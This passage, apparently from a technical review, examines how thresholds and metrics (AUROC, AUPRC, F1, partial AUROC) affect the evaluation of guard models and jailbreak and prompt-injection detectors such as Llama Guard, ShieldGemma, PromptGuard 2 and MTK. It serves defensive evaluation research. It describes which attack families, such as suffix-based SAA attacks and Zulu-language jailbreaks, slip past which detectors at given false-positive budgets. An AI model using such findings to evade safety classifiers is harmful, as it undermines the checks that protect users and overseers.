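In a fairer test, Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts and tested them on 500 others. The false-positive rates were 5.4% with Llama-2, 3.2% with Llama-3, 4.8% with Mistral and 4.2% with Vicuna. Resetting the threshold therefore works when the data used to set it and the data used to test it come from the same source.

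This method mainly requires examples from the new source that someone has confirmed are harmless. Where harm is rare, a developer who wants a 1% false-positive rate could skip nearly all the labelling and flag the top 1% of all traffic. Suppose one message in a thousand is harmful and the threshold catches 60% of those. The flagged harmful messages then make up 0.06% of all traffic, so the false-positive rate is about 0.94% instead of 1%. The threshold is slightly too strict, but that small error is acceptable because it saves labelling thousands of messages.

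The shortcut fails when harm is common. If 7% of messages are harmful and a threshold that flags 5% of all traffic catches 60% of the harmful ones, those account for 4.2 of the 5 percentage points. The threshold then flags only 0.9% of harmless messages, and the classifier misses harm it could have caught within the 5% budget.

Using another classifier to choose the harmless examples carries the opposite risk. That classifier may remove innocent messages that look suspicious, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. The threshold would then be too loose and flag too many harmless messages in real traffic. Thresholds based on WildChat could have this flaw, since its labels come from classifiers.

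When a guard returns only a verdict, the developer can only try other instructions. Fomin asked a Llama model to judge prompts under four instructions. When told to act as a security analyst, the model caught 93% of indirect prompt injections, but it also flagged 40.6% of the harmless OpenOrca prompts and 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. With a version that included three worked examples, the overall false-positive rate fell from 18.9% to 3.5%, but the share of injections caught fell to 46%.

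### What the repair costs in recall

When a carried threshold is too loose, tightening it reduces detection as well as false alarms. The table shows the average share of attacks that each detector caught across twelve types of jailbreak on Llama-2. The false-positive rates are from ToxicChat.

| Detector | False-positive rate, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught | False-positive rate, ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught |
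|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 4.4% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 6.0% | 25.2% |

With the Dolly threshold, MTK appeared to catch nearly every attack with a false-alarm rate of 5%. On real users' prompts, the false-alarm rate at that level of detection was 23.6%. The new threshold would reduce false alarms from 23,600 to 5,400 per 100,000 harmless messages. If one message in a thousand were an attack of the kinds tested, precision would rise from 0.4% to 1.0%.

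Detection rates varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. After the reset, MTK on Llama-2 caught 96.3% of a set of jailbreaks collected from the internet but only 3.4% of attacks in Zulu. At a budget of 1%, no detector that uses a model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any of the four chat models. Many of these detectors had looked much stronger on measures that average over all thresholds.

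The carried threshold had been too strict for HiddenDetect on Mistral. The repair raised the detection rate from 3.7% to 9.4%, which is still too low to be useful.

Resetting the threshold helped Zhang and colleagues even less. At a false-positive rate of about 5%, the transferred probes caught between 6.4% and 14.4% of harmful inputs, averaged over the four layers. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would have caught 5%. When the team used the test labels to choose the best threshold, the probes still caught at most 14.8%. Changing the threshold could not fix this because the probes had largely lost the ability to tell harmful from harmless inputs on the new benchmark.

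Probes trained on the new benchmark caught between 34.4% and 88.9%. The upper end is inflated because 58.5% of MSSBench's records shared an image with the training data. On images absent from the training data, the range was 29.9% to 41.3%. Training on the new source still helped a great deal, but it requires labelled harmful examples, which the threshold repair does not need.

The compliance probe may need only a new threshold when it moves to a new regulatory domain, because it separated violations from compliant texts about as well there as in the old one. But Sadhu and colleagues also found that performance fell to about chance when they moved probes built on safety data to compliance data, or the reverse.

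A developer can find out which situation applies by labelling a small number of harmful inputs from the new source and measuring the share that the classifier flags at the reset threshold. If that share is reasonable, the scores are still useful. If it is barely higher than the false-positive rate, the developer needs a new classifier.

### How many harmless examples are enough?

If a team checks its threshold on 192 harmless prompts and sees no false alarms, the true false-positive rate could still be well above zero. At a rate of F, the chance of seeing no alarms is (1 − F)^192, which stays above 5% until F reaches about 1.6%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3 / n for n examples without an alarm. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 examples without an alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

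A threshold set at a quantile has a similar uncertainty, because another sample of harmless prompts would have put it somewhere else. The ranges below contain the true false-positive rate 95% of the time, if the examples are independent and come from the traffic that the classifier will screen:

| Harmless examples | Budget | Scores above the threshold | Likely range of the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
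| 200 | 5% | 10 | 2.8% to 9.0% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.6% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

A threshold set on 200 examples to flag 1% of messages could easily flag 3%. Relative precision depends mostly on how many scores fall above the threshold, so flagging 0.1% as precisely as 1% takes ten times as many examples. Ten thousand messages from a few hundred users also contain less information than assumed in the table, because one person's messages tend to resemble each other.

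Small errors in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks on Llama-2 at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. Both false-positive rates are within the range expected by chance with a 5% budget and 200 examples, so two teams following the same procedure with different samples could reach opposite conclusions about whether MTK stops this attack.

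More examples reduce only the error due to chance. Karne's 10,000 WildChat prompts were enough to determine the false-positive rate on similar prompts to within about 0.2 percentage points, yet the fine-tuned guards still flagged between 4.8% and 13.7% of XSTest. A few hundred harmless messages from the traffic a classifier will screen can therefore be more useful than many thousands from elsewhere.

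## What AUROC and AUPRC measure, and what they leave out

Because error rates often change when a threshold moves to new data, many researchers compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. They plot the error rates at every possible threshold as a curve and report the area under it. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

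The example classifier has only three scores, so its curves have only a few points:

| Scores flagged | False-positive rate | True-positive rate (recall) | Precision, base rate 50% | Precision, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |
| High | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| High and middle | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.083 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The AUROC, computed as the area under straight lines connecting the ROC points, is 0.93. In random pairs of one harmful and one harmless message, the harmful message scores higher 86.4% of the time, and the two tie 12.3% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same 0.93. A classifier that scores at random gets 0.5. The base rate doesn't affect AUROC because every pair contains one message from each class.

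The usual estimate of AUPRC is average precision. Starting from the strictest threshold, it multiplies the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there, and adds up the results:

- At a base rate of 50%: 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.91
- At a base rate of 1%: 0.60 × 0.38 + 0.30 × 0.083 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.25

Average precision is 0.25 at a base rate of 1% and only 0.04 at a base rate of 0.1%. Joining the precision-recall points with straight lines would overstate the 1% figure as 0.30, because precision drops steeply just after the strict threshold.

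AUPRC doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, but both it and its chance level depend on the base rate. A classifier that scores at random flags the same share of harmful and harmless messages, so its precision at every threshold, and therefore its AUPRC, equals the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.25 is 25 times the chance level when 1% of messages are harmful, while an AUPRC of 0.91 is less than twice the chance level when half are.

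Readers need the base rate to interpret any AUPRC. Inan and colleagues report 0.93 for Llama Guard on prompts about planning crimes and 0.84 on prompts about self-harm. Crime makes up about 28% of their prompts and self-harm about 0.6%, so the self-harm score is more impressive even though it is lower. It is also less certain, because the test set has only about 22 self-harm prompts.

The case for comparing classifiers by area under the curve depends on the claims that the area avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold, that it makes datasets comparable, and that a larger area means a more useful classifier.

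### An area still weights the thresholds

AUROC and AUPRC don't depend on a chosen threshold, which is useful when developers have set theirs by different rules. But both average over many thresholds, most of which may be irrelevant. AUROC is the average true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, and a 1% limit on false positives rules out 99% of that range. For the example classifier, false-positive rates above 10% contribute 0.855 of the 0.93 AUROC.

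This can make a useful classifier look mediocre. If a classifier catches 60% of harmful messages with no false alarms but scores the rest no differently from harmless ones, its AUROC is only 0.80.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived formulas that show how the two areas weight errors. Set the threshold at the score of each harmful input in turn, and write F for the false-positive rate there, q for the share of all inputs flagged and p for the base rate. Then

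AUROC = 1 − average of F

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (F / q)

Dividing by q gives more weight to false positives at strict thresholds, where the classifier flags few examples. Correcting an error near the top of the ranking therefore raises AUPRC more than correcting one further down, while both corrections raise AUROC by the same amount.

Average precision is more sensitive than AUROC to the order of the highest-scoring messages. Suppose a classifier scores five messages that are, from highest score to lowest, harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful and harmless. AUROC and average precision are both 0.50. Swapping the top two messages raises AUROC to 0.67 and average precision to 0.75. Swapping the third and fourth instead also raises AUROC to 0.67, but raises average precision only to 0.58.

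### Comparing results from different datasets

AUPRC is a poor basis for comparing datasets with different base rates. The table sets Llama Guard's published results beside those of the example classifier, whose error rates never change:

| | Llama Guard's own test prompts | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share harmful | 48% | 31% | 7% |
| AUPRC, Llama Guard | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
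| Average precision, example classifier | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The base rate alone lowers the example classifier's scores almost as much as Llama Guard's scores fall on ToxicChat. Llama Guard's drop is therefore not enough to conclude that it has much more trouble telling harmful from harmless prompts on that dataset.

Unlike its AUPRC, Llama Guard's AUROC was higher on ToxicChat than on OpenAI's set. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a family of guards from IBM, reports 0.955 and 0.917 respectively for the same version of Llama Guard. The two studies gave Llama Guard different instructions, and Padhi and colleagues used only the ToxicChat prompts that people had labelled, 12.7% of which were harmful. Even so, the base rate probably explains most of the drop in AUPRC. Two AUPRC figures for "ToxicChat" may also not be comparable if the studies selected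 different prompts.

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, but it does depend on which harmful and harmless examples a dataset contains. The larger Granite Guardian model had an AUROC of 0.98 on replies to XSTest prompts and 0.85 on replies from another dataset, SafeRLHF, a gap that the base rate can't explain.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a threshold chosen on one dataset will work on another. Suppose every harmless prompt scores 0.1 and every harmful one 0.3 in one dataset, and the scores are 0.5 and 0.7 in another. AUROC is 1 on both, but a threshold of 0.2, which makes no errors on the first dataset, flags every harmless prompt in the second. If the datasets are the same size and each is half harmful, pooling them lowers AUROC to 0.75, because the second dataset's harmless prompts score higher than the first's harmful ones.

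*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) examines detectors that flag images unlike those a model was trained on. It objects that benchmarks let the threshold vary from one dataset to the next, whereas a deployed detector needs a single threshold for all inputs. It recommends choosing a threshold without using the test datasets, then applying it to all of them.

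It also proposes a new measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which averages the false-positive and false-negative rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Lower values are better. Two hypothetical detectors both had an AUROC of 100%, but their AUTCs were 5% and 43% because the first left a wide gap between the two classes' scores and the second left a narrow one.

AUTC seems poorly suited to guard models. As the paper acknowledges, AUTC changes when someone rescales the scores, and it rewards scores close to 0 and 1 even where calibrated scores would be less extreme. Many guards are already overconfident. A developer could improve a guard's AUTC by pushing its scores towards 0 and 1, without making any verdict more accurate.

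### High AUROC with almost no detection

A detector can have an AUROC as high as 0.95 and still catch no attacks when its false-positive rate is capped at 5%. This happens if every attack scores higher than 95% of harmless prompts but none exceeds the threshold. With a 1% cap, such a detector's AUROC can be as high as 0.99.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a real case close to this extreme when they tested jailbreak detectors. SAA attacks wrap a harmful request in a template and add a suffix designed to get past the model's safeguards. On Llama-2, the detector MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 against these attacks. Yet it caught only 11.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, but all of them at 7.6%.

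If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would imply detection of about 72% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. MTK detected far fewer because its scores for SAA attacks clustered just below the threshold.

The 500 SAA prompts in the original data all share one harmful request, which could explain the bunching. To test this, Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 attacks with different requests. AUROC was 0.940 and MTK caught 11.2%, almost the same as before. When they removed the suffixes, MTK caught 93.5%.

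On Llama-3, the failure depended less on the exact threshold. The AUROC was 0.918, but the detector caught 0.2% of attacks. The problem was also common among the other detectors. Of 16 pairings of a chat model with a detector that uses its internals, 11 caught less than 20% of at least one large family of attacks despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more against that family. With SAA excluded, 9 pairings still had this problem, mostly because of attacks in Zulu.

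Averaging over attacks further hides such failures. A random seed helps determine MTK's reference prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with about 50 seeds, its average AUROC changed fairly little, but detection of SAA attacks on Mistral ranged from 0 to 100%. The seed in MTK's published settings gave the highest average AUROC on three of the four chat models and the second highest on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about why. A developer who picked a seed by average AUROC would learn little about which attacks the detector would miss.

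A low AUROC can be misleading too. The perplexity detector averaged an AUROC of 0.57 over twelve attack families on Llama-2, little better than chance, but it caught every SAA attack at a 1% budget because SAA suffixes look like gibberish.

AUROC can still help explain why detection is low. On Llama-3, HiddenDetect caught no SAA attacks and MTK caught almost none. HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.09, meaning it gave most attacks lower scores than harmless prompts, so no reasonable threshold could help. MTK's AUROC was 0.918, so a looser threshold would catch many of the attacks, if the developer could accept more false alarms.

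### Is AUPRC better when harm is rare?

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when positive examples are rare, and they often cite *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015), by Saito and Rehmsmeier. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that a ROC plot can make a classifier look more reliable than it is, because a false-positive rate that looks small can still produce far more false alarms than correct detections. A precision-recall plot makes this imbalance visible. The example classifier's ROC curve looks excellent at any base rate, but at a base rate of 0.1%, only 5.7% of the flags from its strict threshold are correct.

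McDermott and colleagues reject the general claim that AUPRC is better than AUROC under class imbalance. Of the 424 publications they found making this claim, 167 cite no source and another 135 cite only works that don't make it. Some of the confusion comes from treating a curve and its area as the same thing. A precision-recall curve can help someone choose a threshold for a known base rate, but this doesn't make its area the right number for comparing models. AUROC tends to look high, but a comparison depends only on whether it ranks the models correctly.

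They argue that the choice should depend on how bad each kind of error is. They recommend AUROC when this is unknown or when misses are especially bad, as in cancer screening. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are the bigger problem, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests, provided that fairness between groups isn't a concern.

Selecting models by AUPRC can be unfair to groups with lower base rates. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, with 5% and 1% positive cases, and repeatedly chose the change that most improved either AUROC or AUPRC. Choosing by AUROC helped both groups about equally, while choosing by AUPRC mainly helped the group with more positives and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, made the ranking worse for the other group. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the effect grew as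 the difference in base rates increased. A guard developer who selects models by AUPRC could similarly end up with one that works best in the languages where harmful prompts are most common.

*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), by Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, also responds to the case for precision-recall curves. It argues that ROC curves are robust to imbalance, while the area under a precision-recall curve depends on the base rate as well as the classifier's performance.

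These replies refute the claim that imbalance alone makes AUPRC the better measure. But McDermott and colleagues separate imbalance too sharply from the choice of measure. If the penalties for misses and false alarms stay fixed, the best threshold gets stricter as harm becomes rarer. The top of the ranking then matters more, and AUPRC gives that part more weight. A guard that screens mostly harmless traffic may therefore need a strict threshold even though each miss is serious.

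That is a good reason to look at high scores, but AUPRC is an indirect way to do it because its value also depends on the test set's base rate.

### Partial AUROC and precision-recall-gain curves

Partial AUROC measures performance at the top of the ranking and does not depend on the base rate. It is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate, often divided by that rate so that a perfect classifier scores 1. The divided value is the average true-positive rate up to the limit. For the example classifier, with ties broken at random, it is 0.30 with a limit of 1% and 0.71 with a limit of 10%. A random classifier would score 0.005 and 0.05.

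The limit is still a choice, and it can change the result greatly. For MTK and the SAA attacks on Llama-2, the reported detection rates imply a partial AUROC of at most 0.11 with a limit of 5%, and at least 0.24 with a limit of 10%. A developer who has already chosen an acceptable false-positive rate can report the detection rate at that point instead, which is easier to understand. Partial AUROC averages over several thresholds, so it depends less on the exact position of any one, but some of those thresholds will be stricter than anyone needs.

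Flach and Kull proposed a different repair in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves* (2015). Their objection is that AUPRC takes an ordinary average of precision, while F1 combines precision and recall with a harmonic mean. AUPRC can therefore favour a model with a lower expected F1. They rescale both quantities so that the base rate becomes 0 and a perfect value stays at 1:

precision gain = (precision − p) / ((1 − p) × precision)

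recall gain = (recall − p) / ((1 − p) × recall)

With T for the true-positive rate and o for the odds of harm, p / (1 − p), these formulas simplify to

precision gain = 1 − F / T

recall gain = 1 − o × (1 − T) / T

A random classifier has F equal to T, so its precision gain is 0 at every threshold, and the area under its curve is also 0. This area therefore has a fixed chance level, which AUPRC lacks. It is also correct to join points with straight lines on this scale, unlike on an ordinary precision-recall plot.

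The area under a precision-recall-gain curve still depends on the base rate, because recall gain is calculated from it. For the example classifier, the area rises from 0.90 at a base rate of 50% to 0.98 at 1%, whereas average precision falls. At 1%, recall between 1% and 10% takes up 91% of the horizontal axis. Two guards that perform alike up to a recall of 10% would therefore have nearly the same area even if one was much better at catching the remaining 90% of harmful messages. Precision-recall-gain curves suit developers who want a high F1 on data where harm is fairly common, but when harm is rare, they compress the range of recall that matters most.

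### What guard developers report

Artificial Analysis, which ranks guards by average F1, notes that there is no common standard for measuring them. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (2026), a comparison of 14 guards, treats recall as the critical measure, on the grounds that missed harm is the greater risk. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, emphasise F1 and the false-positive rate for a guard adapted to Taiwanese users. They report a false-positive rate 3.7 percentage points, or 94.9%, lower than the strongest rival's, which implies rates of about 0.2% and 3.9%. These figures describe each guard at a single threshold.

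Inan and colleagues followed earlier work at OpenAI in making AUPRC their main measure for Llama Guard. They argued that AUPRC focuses on unsafe content and helps users choose a threshold for their own needs. The precision-recall curve helps with that choice, but the area under it alone does not give a threshold.

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024), a benchmark of 40 datasets, uses F1, or recall for datasets in which every example is unsafe. Bassani and Sanchez rejected AUPRC because they found that it "overemphasizes models' Precision at the expense of Recall" and hides important details. The same objection appears on the benchmark's public leaderboard, also called GuardBench.

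Average precision gives every step of recall the same weight, so high precision at low recall can account for most of the score. At a base rate of 1%, 90% of the example classifier's average precision comes from the strict threshold, which misses 40% of harmful messages. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user can change the threshold.

Two guards tested by Padhi and colleagues illustrate the point. The false-positive rates at the default threshold follow from the published precision, recall and dataset sizes:

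| | Granite Guardian 2B | ShieldGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Recall at the default threshold | 74.7% | 29.5% |
| False-positive rate at the default threshold | about 33% | about 4% |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 10% | 50.4% | 39.9% |

For a user who must accept the default verdicts, Bassani and Sanchez are right. The areas are almost equal, yet one guard misses about 25% of harmful content and the other about 70%. For a user who can move the threshold, F1 at the default setting is the more misleading measure. Most of the difference in recall comes from where the defaults lie, and at a common false-positive rate the gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to about 11. (Padhi and colleagues gave ShieldGemma only its policy on dangerous content, which may explain some of its misses.)

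Bassani and Sanchez also prefer F1 because it doesn't require probabilities, which makes it easier to include closed models. This is a sound practical reason, but it had little bearing on their own study, which tested only open models. Bassani's published software for the benchmark records the probability each guard assigns to a text being unsafe, so it collects the scores needed to compute AUROC and AUPRC.

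Padhi and colleagues report AUROC, AUPRC and F1, but warn that the two areas under the curve can mislead when an application needs few false positives. They therefore also report partial AUROC and the share of harmful inputs detected at fixed false-positive rates. Their 8-billion-parameter model has an AUROC of 0.871 and an AUPRC of 0.846. It detects 67.6% of harmful inputs at a false-positive rate of 10%, 29.0% at 1% and 7.2% at 0.1%.

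These detection rates are much more useful than AUROC or AUPRC to a developer who must keep false positives very low. However, the detection rate at a 0.1% false positive rate is imprecise. The combined test data contain about 6,700 harmless examples, so the threshold depends on the six or seven that score highest.

### Guards and datasets that yield no curve

A guard that returns only a verdict gives a single point on the ROC plot. Software will still compute an AUROC by joining that point to the corners, but the result is balanced accuracy. For the example classifier, that is 0.90 at the loose threshold and 0.80 at the strict one, compared with an AUROC of 0.93 from its scores. Comparing one guard's AUROC from scores with another's from verdicts therefore puts the second at a disadvantage.

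Inan and colleagues reported no AUPRC for GPT-4 or Microsoft's Azure service. This was unavoidable for GPT-4, but Azure's severity levels from 0 to 6 provide six useful thresholds, enough for a coarse curve. Scores don't have to be probabilities to calculate AUROC or AUPRC, as long as higher scores mean that harm is more likely.

Single-class datasets don't yield useful curves, even when a guard returns detailed scores. AUROC is undefined because there are no pairs of harmful and harmless examples to compare, and every classifier has an average precision of 1 on an all-harmful set. Of GuardBench's 40 datasets, 19 have only one class. Padhi and colleagues leave their two all-harmful sets out of the results for individual datasets but include them in the combined AUROC. The harmful prompts from those sets are then ranked against harmless examples from other sources, so the combined figure partly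 reflects how the guard's scores differ between sources.

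## Cases where the choice of threshold changed which classifier ranked first

Suppose two companies sell the same three-score example classifier under different names, one with the strict threshold and the other with the loose one. On a test set where half the messages are harmful, the product with the loose threshold ranks first by F1, 0.90 to 0.75. They would tie if both were set to the same false-positive rate.

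Even when two classifiers are compared at the same false-positive rate, which one ranks first can depend on the rate chosen. The example classifier catches 60% of harmful messages at a false-positive rate of 1% and 90% at a rate of 10%. Another classifier that catches 50% at 1% and 95% at 10% is worse at the lower rate and better at the higher one. Their ROC curves cross, so the choice between them depends on how many false alarms the user will accept.

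The ranking can change because the classifiers were compared at mismatched thresholds, a flaw that researchers can fix by matching false-positive rates. It can also change because the classifiers' curves cross, which is a real difference between them that a single ranking can't show. Published results include examples of both, and some where the cause is unclear.

### A probe against PromptGuard 2

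The clearest case of mismatched thresholds comes from Fomin, who compared a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with PromptGuard 2, Meta's small text classifier for prompt attacks. As before, each dataset was new to the probe that Fomin tested on it. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, while PromptGuard 2 flagged 0.4%. Fomin also tested the probe at a threshold of 0.9 and at one that matched PromptGuard 2's false-positive rate. The table shows the share of attacks caught:

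| Attack | PromptGuard 2 | Probe at 0.5 | Probe at 0.9 | Probe, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 36.7% | 69.7% | 64.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 71.2% | 59.5% | 20.4% |
| Indirect prompt injections | 37.3% | 66.7% | 53.1% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 100% | 79.2% | 68.7% | 11.5% |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 6.8% | 3.7% | 0.4% |

Matching the false-positive rates reverses the order for jailbreaks and for indirect injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails. The probe stays ahead on harmful requests, and PromptGuard 2 stays ahead on password extraction. Fomin writes in the list of contributions that probes lead PromptGuard 2 on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates, but PromptGuard 2 leads in the matched results.

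In 100,000 messages that include 100 jailbreaks, the probe at a threshold of 0.5 would catch 71 jailbreaks and raise about 6,800 false alarms. PromptGuard 2 would catch about 49 and raise 400. Even at a threshold of 0.9, the probe would raise nine times as many false alarms as PromptGuard 2. With its threshold set to match PromptGuard 2's 400 false alarms, the probe would catch only 20 jailbreaks.

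These results don't show whether the two ROC curves cross. At a false-positive rate of 6.8%, PromptGuard 2 would catch at least 48.5% of jailbreaks, because loosening a threshold never removes a detection, but it is unknown whether it would catch more than the probe's 71.2%. The matched comparison therefore favours PromptGuard 2 for users who need a very low false-positive rate, but doesn't show which classifier is better for other users.

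The perfect score on password extraction is also weak evidence of skill. All the prompts begin with the same system message about a secret password, so a classifier that reacts to that message flags them all. Two other text classifiers that Fomin tested also scored 100%.

One of those two, made by the company Deepset, caught at least 96.6% of every type of attack in the table, more than the probe did at any of its thresholds. But it also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts, so a ranking by detection alone can mean little.

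### Detectors whose curves cross

Tehabsim and colleagues gave every jailbreak detector the same false-positive budget, so their comparison mostly avoids the problem of mismatched thresholds. They set thresholds on ToxicChat prompts for budgets of 1% and 5%. The table gives the average share of attacks caught across twelve types of jailbreak:

| Chat model | MTK, 1% budget | Linear probe, 1% budget | MTK, 5% budget | Linear probe, 5% budget |
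|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 12.5% | 36.3% | 57.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 17.4% | 41.6% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.0% | 28.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 36.9% | 18.8% | 55.4% | 40.3% |

On Llama-3 and Mistral, MTK ranks first of the five detectors under the 5% budget. Under the 1% budget, the linear probe ranks first and MTK falls to third, behind GradSafe. Many attacks apparently get MTK scores between the two thresholds, so MTK detects them only under the 5% budget.

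The evidence is stronger for Llama-3 than for Mistral because the two detectors had nearly the same false-positive rates on Llama-3. Of 500 harmless test prompts, MTK flagged 16 and the probe flagged 15 under the 5% false-positive budget. Under the 1% budget, MTK flagged 3 and the probe flagged 2, and the probe caught more than twice as many attacks.

On Mistral, MTK flagged 24 harmless prompts at its threshold for the 5% budget, while the probe flagged 14 at its own, so part of MTK's lead may come from a looser threshold. MTK's result also depends on which reference prompts it uses. In a separate experiment, Tehabsim and colleagues averaged its detection over three sets of reference prompts. Based on their figures, the average was about 47% on Mistral, below the probe's 50.6%, and about 72% on Llama-3, still above the probe's 68.3%.

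Tehabsim and colleagues warn that their table is "not a ranking of detectors". They had to port GradSafe to three of the four chat models and used an adapted version of HiddenDetect, so a poor score for either could reflect the adaptation. That possibility doesn't weaken the comparison between MTK and the linear probe, because they ran MTK's released code and built the probe themselves.

AUROC would have been a poor guide to the best detector under the 1% budget. The detector with the highest average AUROC caught the most attacks on three of the four chat models under the 5% budget, but only on Llama-2 under the 1% budget.

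### ShieldGemma's published lead

*ShieldGemma* (2024), the paper that introduced Google's guard of that name, compares guards under unequal threshold rules. For guards that provide probabilities, it reports optimal F1, which means that the test labels determine the threshold. For WildGuard, it reports the F1 of the guard's own verdicts. The results on the two public datasets in the comparison were:

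| | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B, optimal F1 | 0.821 | 0.694 |
| WildGuard, F1 of its verdicts | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, AUPRC | 0.907 | 0.782 |
| First Llama Guard, AUPRC | 0.847 | 0.626 |

ShieldGemma's average lead over WildGuard is 4.3 percentage points of F1. ShieldGemma's F1 was reported at its best threshold, so it can't be lower than its F1 at a threshold chosen in advance. WildGuard's F1 might also have been higher than the published figure at its own best threshold. *ShieldGemma* describes WildGuard as a guard with binary output, but Liu and colleagues obtained scores from its verdict tokens, so a fairer comparison was possible.

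Even with this advantage, ShieldGemma 9B and the smallest ShieldGemma model both score below WildGuard on ToxicChat, so the paper's claim that all its models outperform all the baselines is wrong for that dataset.

The comparison with the first Llama Guard is fairer because it uses AUPRC for both models. ShieldGemma 9B leads by 10.8 points on average. But the Llama Guard figures come from earlier papers, so differences in instructions or data preparation could account for some of the gap.

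The public leaderboard that accompanies Bassani and Sanchez's GuardBench ranks the same two guards in the opposite order, with an average F1 of 72.7 out of 100 for the first Llama Guard and 70.9 for ShieldGemma 9B. Llama Guard leads by about four points on English prompts and six on English responses, while ShieldGemma is slightly ahead on German and French prompts. The leaderboard does not list a threshold. The usual default is 0.5, and if ShieldGemma's scores tend to be low, that default would lower its F1 without affecting its AUPRC.

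This reversal can't be attributed to the threshold alone, because the datasets also differ. GuardBench's leaderboard covers more than 30,000 prompts in each of five languages and 33,000 English conversations, while the AUPRC lead comes from two English datasets. Either guard might suit one collection better than the other.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ShieldGemma 9B and the first Llama Guard on the same data, generated from the written policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies. Based on each guard's own verdicts, ShieldGemma 9B had the higher F1 in five of twelve subject areas and Llama Guard in the other seven. The ranking therefore varied by subject even though the thresholds did not change.

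Both guards missed most of the harmful content in nearly every area. In finance, ShieldGemma 9B caught 1.0% and Llama Guard 13.5%. Looser thresholds might have changed the order, but Kang and colleagues don't report AUPRC, which could help settle the question. They say they left it out because several commercial guards provide no scores and nobody has shown that token probabilities are calibrated. The lack of scores is an obstacle for those services, but AUPRC doesn't require calibrated scores.

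The same results include two versions of NVIDIA's Aegis guard, one permissive and one defensive. The defensive version caught more harmful content in all twelve areas. By F1, the permissive version beat Llama Guard 2 in five areas, and the defensive version beat it in ten. The two versions are separate models, so switching between them is only roughly like moving a threshold. Qwen3Guard offers a similar choice within one model through its strict and loose modes, so its F1 is hard to interpret without knowing which mode was used.

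### Two measures on the same prompts

A cleaner test holds the data fixed and changes only the measure. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, provide one. They built a safety benchmark in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and they report AUPRC, F1 and false-positive rates for the same guards on the same texts. One part consists of prompts that native speakers wrote about local culture. The averages for the English versions include these:

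| Guard | AUPRC | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.958 | 0.225 | 0.1% |
| LionGuard-2 | 0.958 | 0.891 | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.918 | 0.744 | 0.7% |

ShieldGemma 2B has the same AUPRC as LionGuard-2 but only about a quarter of its F1. Its AUPRC is higher than the small Llama Guard's, but its F1 is much lower. With so few false alarms, an F1 of 0.225 implies that ShieldGemma 2B caught only about 13% of the harmful prompts. It ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones very well, but most of the harmful ones scored below the threshold.

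The reversal also changes which system ranks first. Among the 22 systems with both an AUPRC and an F1 on general English prompts, Llama Guard 3 8B ranks first by AUPRC (0.939) but tenth by F1 (0.841). The nine systems with a higher F1 flagged between 25% and 44% of harmless prompts, compared with 12% for Llama Guard. The system with the highest F1, a general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters, flagged 32%. More than half of these prompts are harmful, and on such data false alarms lower F1 only slightly.

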